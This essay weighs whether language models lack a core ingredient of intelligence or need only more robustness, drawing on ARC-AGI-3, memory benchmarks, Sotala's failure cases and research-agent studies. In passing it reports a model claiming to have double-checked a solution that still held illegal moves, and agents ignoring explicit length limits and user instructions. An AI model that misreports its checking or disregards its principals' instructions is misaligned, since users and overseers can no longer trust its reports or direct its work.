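- *DiG-bench* (2026) includes a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on text versions of five public games. The model cleared every level of all five. The versions were not exact copies, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that seeing the grid was a large part of the difficulty.
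- In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did about three times as well when the software kept its reasoning and summarised old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3% and compares it with the official 7.8%. But the 7.8% was for hidden games. The official score on the public games was 13.3%, which fits a tripling, so OpenAI probably used those.
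- Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99%. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% in the official test.

The last result makes the method look better than it is. *Schema* (2026), the paper version, reports that the researchers used the 25 public games, which are easier and open to study, and that they reran games with low scores and kept the better result. The launch paper warns about such software, reporting that one version raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra, however, later built rule-based models of hidden games without being told to, so models seem to have begun doing for themselves what outside software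 once helped them do. The launch paper had predicted this, citing step-by-step reasoning, which started as a way of prompting models and later became part of their training.

Training on similar games may explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra also came out after the benchmark, so it may have benefited in the same way. Practice on similar games would teach a model how such games tend to work, though it wouldn't reveal the rules of a hidden one. People who play a lot of video games have a similar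 advantage.

ARC Prize itself cautions that mastering the benchmark doesn't prove general intelligence. Its reason, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is that closed games with fixed rules leave out much of the real world's complexity. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### A score of zero for memory

A player of ARC-AGI-3 never needs to remember one game while playing the next, so the benchmark can't measure lasting learning. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure it along with nine other abilities. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and they took their list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points:

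| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term storage is the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. It includes recalling the gist of a story, repeating a sequence after a delay and sticking to a user's preferences over time. A follow-up, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), breaks down the long-term storage score and lists zeros for associations, meaningful material and exact recall.

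How much this matters depends on how one combines the scores. With a simple total, perfect storage would have raised GPT-5 only from 57 to 67, which suggests that memory was one gap among several. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight and doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. The follow-up also uses the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero however high the other nine are. Neither method is obviously right, because a person with profound amnesia can still reason well but could not hold most jobs.

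These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, and some are certainly out of date. For example, the list of reasoning skills includes working out unstated rules from feedback, which Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Storage scores may have changed less, because any system with frozen weights will score zero on a test of lasting memory in the model itself. Reynolds says models use long contexts and outside databases to "fake persistence". But people keep diaries and look things up too, so the important question is how well the substitutes work.

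### Are notes and long contexts enough?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks developers need only keep scaling up current systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning, according to Transformer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that LLMs would transform the world even if they never learned continually. The speed-up that METR measured in Anthropic's research supports this claim, since it happened with models that people had to brief on each task.

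ARC-AGI-3 results roughly show how much a model loses when it has to rely on its own notes. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with notes alone and 98.4% when it also kept its reasoning. Astra's notes evidently left out things it later needed. But the software that produced the higher score also condensed long records, so a good summary can preserve most of what matters. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for a paper in the 2026 ARC Prize with another approach, in which the model keeps a complete history and searches it with code.

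Most of these games take a person a few minutes, but a job lasts years. The programmer who writes Second Thoughts says that finishing one part of a large project may leave him with a trick for testing the code, or a slight doubt that will combine with 20 others and make him rethink the whole plan. Few people would write such things down. A longer context could keep them, but it takes much more computation, because in the standard design a model compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons.

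Some researchers are trying to let weights change after release. Google's Titans design puts a small memory network beside the main model. The small network updates its weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. In November 2025 Google also published Nested Learning, an approach more explicitly inspired by the brain.

Competitors for the ARC Prize have gone further with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. It raised the best score on the original puzzles to 53.5% in 2024. On the harder second set, a model with 4 billion weights used it to win with 24% in 2025. Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal credits that year's progress partly to adaptation during the test. These contests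 show that learning after the main training can help a great deal, but they score only the puzzle at hand, not whether the model is better at the work a month later.

The heads of the laboratories have been more optimistic than Patel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The year's most striking results don't strictly fulfil that prediction, because the models in ARC-AGI-3 learned within a game and didn't have to retain anything afterwards. The results come closer to fulfilling it if fixed weights and well-organised records can count as a satisfying solution. Patel's forecast that lasting learning would take years has therefore held so far, but the lack of such learning has limited the models less than the word "bottleneck"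 suggests.

Some people expect that a full solution would let copies of a model learn every job as apprentices and then pool what they know. Second Thoughts doubts that pooling will be easy, because a copy that worked as an accountant and one that worked as a therapist will have changed in different directions. The accountant copy will also have learned its clients' secrets, which the merged model must not reveal.

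### How far away is a new paradigm?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. His main example is the human brain. All 8 billion people have basically the same brain design, and one who wants to do industrial design can figure it out. He attributes this ability mainly to the cortex's learning algorithm, and thinks LLMs instead get much of their competence by imitating people. He expects that once a system built on the right algorithm does something impressive that LLMs can't, turning it into a superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of research.

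Critics reply that the first versions of any new method will be weak and inefficient, and that developers will combine them with LLMs, so progress should be more gradual. Evolution also works by small steps, which suggests that parts of the brain's algorithm are useful on their own. Byrnes answers that a system with only some of the parts may do nothing that LLMs can't already do. The core algorithm may also not be simple. Second Thoughts guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices that evolution has optimised. Nobody has found the algorithm, so its simplicity remains a conjecture, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that LLMs can do at least some "figuring things out".

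In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even if human-level AI needs a new paradigm, it isn't necessarily far off. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t / (T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance that an equally important advance will arrive within nine years and a 25% chance that it will arrive within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance within about five years.

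The formula is a weak guide because it uses only the age of the last breakthrough. It also doesn't predict whether the next one will supply what LLMs lack. Alexander's other argument is better. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but they spent most of that time building larger systems. They now have the computers, so they could scale up a new method quickly and continue from wherever LLMs had stopped. He therefore recommends that even people who think LLMs will fall short forecast AI by extending the current trend. If Byrnes is right, that trend will give little warning, because progress on LLMs won't show how close anyone is to finding the algorithm.

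## What evidence would separate the two views?

Making models more reliable and seeing whether anything is still missing might not settle the dispute, because unreliability may itself be a symptom of a missing ingredient. Ruthenis made this point, arguing that a model working from stored templates will go wrong wherever the template fits badly.

Suppose two agents each make a mistake on 10% of steps. One understands the job well enough to notice and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, so 1% of its steps remain wrong and it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. The other repairs only three in ten, so 7% of its steps remain wrong and it completes the task 23% of the time. Counting completed tasks shows only that the second agent is less reliable. If more training then halves the mistakes it makes, its success rate will rise to 49%. It will seem that the agent just needed to be more reliable,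 even though it still doesn't understand the job well enough to repair most of its mistakes.

Evidence that separates the two views therefore has to show why models fail as well as how often.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but has made a mistake, while one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

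Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines. He gives two examples of how psychologists use it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They know that objects fall but have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, but he learned few words and never mastered the grammar.

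LLMs are like the babies on the robustness view and like Nim on the missing-ingredient view. In both of Firestone's examples, psychologists found the answer by removing a suspected obstacle and testing again.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide an LLM's competence:

- **Extra demands of the task.** A model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, yet assign a higher probability to the grammatical one.
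- **Too little computation.** A model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can write out its reasoning.
- **Interference.** A small network may have learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic while answers it memorised earlier still get in the way.

Overlooking such obstacles can reverse a result. In one experiment, people beat language models at handling sentences nested inside other sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

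This defence can go too far, because if every failure can be blamed on an obstacle, no result will ever show that a competence is missing. Millière and Rathkopf respond by looking at the mechanism. They argue that an obstacle excuses a failure only if the fault lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. This rule is sensible but hard to apply. For example, LLMs had matched people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which LLMs did badly without running a program. The two sides would disagree about whether counting is a distraction from the analogy or part of understanding it.

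### Dry tracks and cold rain

Steven Byrnes, who thinks LLMs lack a core of intelligence, objects to treating reliability and robustness as the same thing. Engineers might make a car 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track, but in cold rain at high speed it might be 10% reliable, or not reliable at all. He accepts that LLMs can become 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific setting, but they still sometimes go badly wrong in strange situations. For example, after years of work nobody had made an LLM that users couldn't "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its safety training.

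Byrnes was writing about safety. Companies have an enormous incentive to build AI that can found and run businesses for years, doing things that nobody has thought of. Developers can't safely test an AI in those conditions beforehand, so they will have to extrapolate from easier ones. He thinks they can do this only if they deeply understand how the system works.

His argument is about what engineers understand, but it also affects how to interpret test scores, because even near-perfect scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show that an ingredient is missing, though, since a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions may need only improvements to the parts it already has. Jailbreaks are also an unusually harsh test, because people search for the one prompt that works, and confidence tricksters can find a story that works on most people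 too.

### Sotala's surprising failures

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala argues for a missing ingredient by pointing to failures that are surprising in models with such wide abilities. In his sliding puzzle, the distances from the six pieces to their targets add up to 15 squares, so any solution takes at least 15 moves. Detours add moves in pairs because the piece has to come back, so every legal solution has an odd number of moves. GPT-4.5's answer, described in its output as "carefully reasoned and optimized", had 30 moves, which is too long and also impossible because 30 is even.

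His other examples, some from other users, involve no puzzle at all:

- Claude and several versions of GPT kept asking two or three questions at a time after he had told them to ask exactly one.
- OpenAI's o1 lost at tic-tac-toe in the same way again and again within one conversation. In the last game it conceded when it was one move from winning.
- Claude suggested that two federal agents investigating a haunted hospital should pose as health inspectors, though they could have used their own legal authority.
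- A character left an item in a jacket in the closet, and later in the scene Claude had her touch it in her pocket.

Sotala thinks the models often applied a familiar pattern without checking whether it fitted. Undercover agents in fiction usually pose as someone, so Claude's agents did too. Claude recognised the problem as soon as he pointed it out. Sotala says he made the same kind of mistake when he once decided to pass the time during a power cut by playing a video game.

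Sotala concludes that the models' learning generalises poorly. Later success on these examples would not change his mind, because it would show only that developers had fixed these particular failures.

One reader tested how much of the puzzle's difficulty came from the format by solving it in text, without drawing or copying anything. He forgot that he had moved a piece, confused the current position with the target, and laid out the board wrongly, but he reached the 15-move solution. So people make mistakes when working in text too. He kept noticing his mistakes, however, whereas Claude wrote that it had double-checked its solution and still offered illegal moves.

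Sotala also lowered his probability that reasoning models make no difference to the overall picture, from 70% to at most 30%. In the discussion below the post, he realised that a model could learn a few general habits that might catch most of the failures, such as checking whether anything it had written contradicted what came before.

### How later models do on such tasks

Readers soon reported that o1 and o3 had solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right kind of search but didn't run it, and answered 23. In August 2025, GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the old way when it answered quickly, but it won when it reasoned first. The models that now master ARC-AGI-3 have to track positions on a grid and also work out the rules, so they can probably solve a nine-square puzzle with stated rules.

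New failures of the same type have appeared, as Sotala predicted. In February 2026, people began asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, 42 of 53 models in one test recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A later study of six open models found that the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. On a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

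Each model took the car-wash test only once, so the results can't distinguish an occasional mistake from a consistent one. IBM's commentary attributed the failures partly to the question's ambiguous intent. Eleven models recommended driving, so the failure isn't common to all LLMs. Because the question became famous, a newer model that answers correctly may have learned the answer from news coverage.

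### Could either view turn out to be wrong?

A commenter on Sotala's post, who also wrote *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, urged caution because so many claims about what LLMs can't do had proved wrong within months. Sotala replied that one could also say that people had announced with each new model that it no longer relied on templates, and had been wrong each time.

Neither view comes with an expected failure rate, so people can hold on to either one whatever the evidence. Defenders of the missing-ingredient view can keep pointing to absurd failures even when these are rare. If a model fails one easy task in 1,000 and users try 10,000, they will find about ten failures to post online. Defenders of the robustness view can keep replying that the model can do the task sometimes. If "sometimes" includes one success in a billion attempts, no experiment could show that a model can't do something.

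Sotala's post contains one claim that could be proved wrong. He said he would change his mind if larger models' generalisation went back to improving at its earlier rate. To make both views testable, researchers could have a panel write several hundred new tasks that nearly all adults can do, keep them secret, and run each model on each task 300 times. They would have to decide beforehand whether models may write programs, and write a new set of tasks for the next generation of models.

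The missing-ingredient view predicts that every new set will include some tasks that models fail on all 300 attempts, even after developers have fixed the earlier failures. If the share of such tasks shrinks towards zero over several generations of models, the view is wrong about ordinary tasks. The robustness view predicts that models will solve nearly all the tasks at least occasionally, and more often than they would by guessing. It is wrong if models keep failing the same kind of task while improving on everything else.

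### Four tests

Easy tasks can't reveal everything that human-level reasoning needs. The table sets out four more demanding tests.

| Test | Robustness view predicts | Missing-ingredient view predicts | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one failure, then try related ones | Most related failures disappear | Related failures remain | Mixed: training often helps with similar problems but less with new combinations |
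| Add voting and checking to familiar and unfamiliar tasks | Both improve equally | Unfamiliar tasks improve much less | Indirect: checking works well against a known answer and has failed in open-ended research |
| Train a model on text up to a date, then look for later discoveries | Occasional discoveries, more as reliability improves | No discovery that needs a new concept | AI has made new discoveries in mathematics, mostly on questions people had posed |
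| Give models long, unfamiliar work | Steady gains on every kind of work | Some kinds of work stop improving | Rapid gains on freelance projects, large differences between kinds of research task |

### Fixing one failure

Developers could test this with a family of questions that models seem to fail for the same reason, such as missing an unstated requirement, as in the car-wash question. Suppose training a model on half of the questions raises its success on that half from 20% to 90%. If its success on the other half rises to 80%, most of the improvement has carried over. If it rises only to 27%, the model has learned little beyond the training examples.

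The closest existing evidence is mixed. Sotala quotes a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues trained LLMs on logic puzzles. The models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but still struggled with slight variations of them, even though they consistently improved on new puzzles. Sun and colleagues found that training models on mathematical skills helped much more with harder problems than with problems that combined skills.

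A large improvement on the related tasks would count against the claim that LLMs learn only case by case. It wouldn't by itself confirm the robustness view, because the training might have given the model an ability it lacked. To find out, the developers would need to take the model from before the training, run it many times on the related tasks, and see whether it ever solved them.

### Checking unfamiliar work

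A fair comparison needs familiar and unfamiliar tasks that the model solves equally often on a single try. Otherwise, voting across repeated tries will help less on the unfamiliar tasks because they are harder. If voting still helps much less on the unfamiliar tasks, the model's failures there are more consistent, which would suggest that it lacks something.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* shows how much checking depends on having something to check against. It describes eight projects in which scientists used agents to repair or rewrite old programs. In one, they rebuilt a tool that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome, then ran the old and new versions on the same data. The results agreed in more than 99.8% of cases. But across the eight projects, agents could not reliably judge whether their own work was scientifically correct,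 so people spent much of their time verifying it.

The other study gave agents nothing to compare their work with. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, obtained two unpublished papers on AI and asked agents to investigate the same questions. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

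The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and never fundamentally changed direction. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day, often because of tests on poor or artificial data. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent.

The check worked, but the agents couldn't work out what to do with its results, so better error detection would not have saved either paper. The agents also ignored explicit limits on the paper's length, much as Claude had ignored Sotala's instruction to ask one question.

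Two papers are a very small sample, however. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Members of the team disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they committed themselves too early and couldn't make use of criticism, a problem that might be easier to fix with training or better software.

### Discoveries after a cutoff date

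The third test would check whether a model can make a discovery that was left out of its training data. For example, researchers could train an LLM only on text from before 1858, when Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the theory of natural selection, and then ask it why species differ from one island to the next.

The most serious practical problem is that later knowledge can leak into the experiment. If a collection holds 100 million documents and one in 100,000 has the wrong date or a modern editor's note, 1,000 documents may contain later knowledge. The questions can also give away the answer, because a tester who knows it also knows which facts to mention. Far less text survives from before 1858 than developers use today, and that alone might make the model reason badly. Researchers could check for this by giving the model problems that people had already solved by then.

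A model's failure to think of natural selection would also prove little, since nearly every naturalist of the time failed to think of it too. The best discoveries to test are those that two people made independently, because this suggests that the necessary ideas were already available. Researchers could run the model thousands of times. If the robustness view is right, the model should occasionally produce the right idea, and more often produce the steps towards it.

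Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of this test. Their network, trained on orbits, did not arrive at Newton's law, but it had no language or mathematics to reason in.

Work on open problems applies the same idea with today as the cutoff. Mathematics has produced clear successes, such as the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on existing discoveries that no model could have read, and the agents failed. In mathematics, people had stated exactly what would count as an answer, while the two research projects left the agents to decide what was worth finding out. A historical model could help show whether that difference explains the results, because experimenters could state the question precisely in some trials and leave it open in others.

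### Long, unfamiliar work

Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who covers AI forecasts, counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions about when AGI will arrive. The Remote Labor Index measures messy work directly, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). An agent carries out each project from start to finish, and it succeeds if its work meets the standard a client would expect from a professional. The median project is about 11.5 hours of work for $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety.

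When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by summer 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result has risen from six projects to 99 in 13 months.

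That is hard to reconcile with a missing ingredient that blocks most paid work. But length alone doesn't explain the remaining failures. GPT-6 Astra has a 12-hour time horizon at 50% success on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. Half of the freelance projects take less than 11.5 hours, so if they were like METR's tasks, Astra should complete more than half of those, and therefore more than a quarter of the whole set. Its actual score is lower. The difference is small and time horizons are uncertain, but the lower score suggests that the kind of work matters too. Running Fable 5.2 again on the 141 projects it failed would show how many of those failures were slips.

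OpenAI's figures on its own research show the effect of the kind of work more clearly. In October 2026, doubling the length of a task lowered its agents' estimated success rate by only 11 points, from 46% to 35%. Success varied much more between kinds of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

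If compounding slips were the main cause of failure, task length should matter more than it does here. However, some kinds of task may also take longer than others. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its agents' improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

### What still goes wrong

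According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents still have trouble with research judgement, experiment planning and software quality. Some of their work looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct. OpenAI's researchers also complain that the agents lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

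Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August, which might be because they were bad at it or because nobody asked them to. By November there were signs of change. Pretraining researchers had credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas to people.

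An agent that judges poorly may be missing the ability to judge well, or it may have that ability but apply it unreliably. A laboratory could find out which by asking the agent 100 times to rank the same 20 proposed experiments, whose results are known but unpublished. If the rankings vary widely but their average is good, the agent has some judgement and uses it inconsistently. If the rankings agree with one another and are wrong, making the agent more reliable won't improve them.

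A task's length and its unfamiliarity also need separate tests. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. That is a very long job, but people have built many operating systems and written a great deal about how to do it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues worked for less time and failed at something new. The two groups of agents used different software and had different aims, so the contrast is only suggestive. A laboratory could give the same agents both long, familiar jobs and shorter, unfamiliar ones.

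### Three ways to misread the results

Developers may train on a test or on very similar tasks. Generating new problems at random helps guard against this. The commenter who argued with him was designing a test in which models run experiments to work out the rules of an invented system, so that no training data could contain the answer.

Scaffolding, the software around a model, makes it hard to tell what has improved. The summer results on the Remote Labor Index came from newer models with better scaffolding, so comparing them with earlier scores can't show how much each contributed. Running the old models with the new scaffolding would separate the two effects. It also matters whether the scaffolding only preserves a model's own reasoning or does part of the reasoning for it, as it did in Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi experiment.

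Unfair human baselines can favour either side. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one such bias "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of critics who expect near-perfect grammar from a model but overlook people's slips. Several readers of Sotala's post made a similar point about generalisation, saying that students who learn to solve a puzzle often fail to recognise it under different names. Another reader attributed this to bad teaching rather than to the brain's limited ability to generalise.

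Even experts don't score 100% on most tests. On one that asks questions about scientific papers, people with PhDs got 83.5% and the best AI system got 38.8%, according to R&D World, so the system was about 45 points below the experts, rather than the 61 points suggested by comparing it with a perfect score. The Remote Labor Index has the same problem, because a typical freelancer would not get a perfect score. If its judges gave the same 240 briefs to a second group of professionals and assessed their work without knowing who had done it, the result would show how far a score of 41.3% is from human level.
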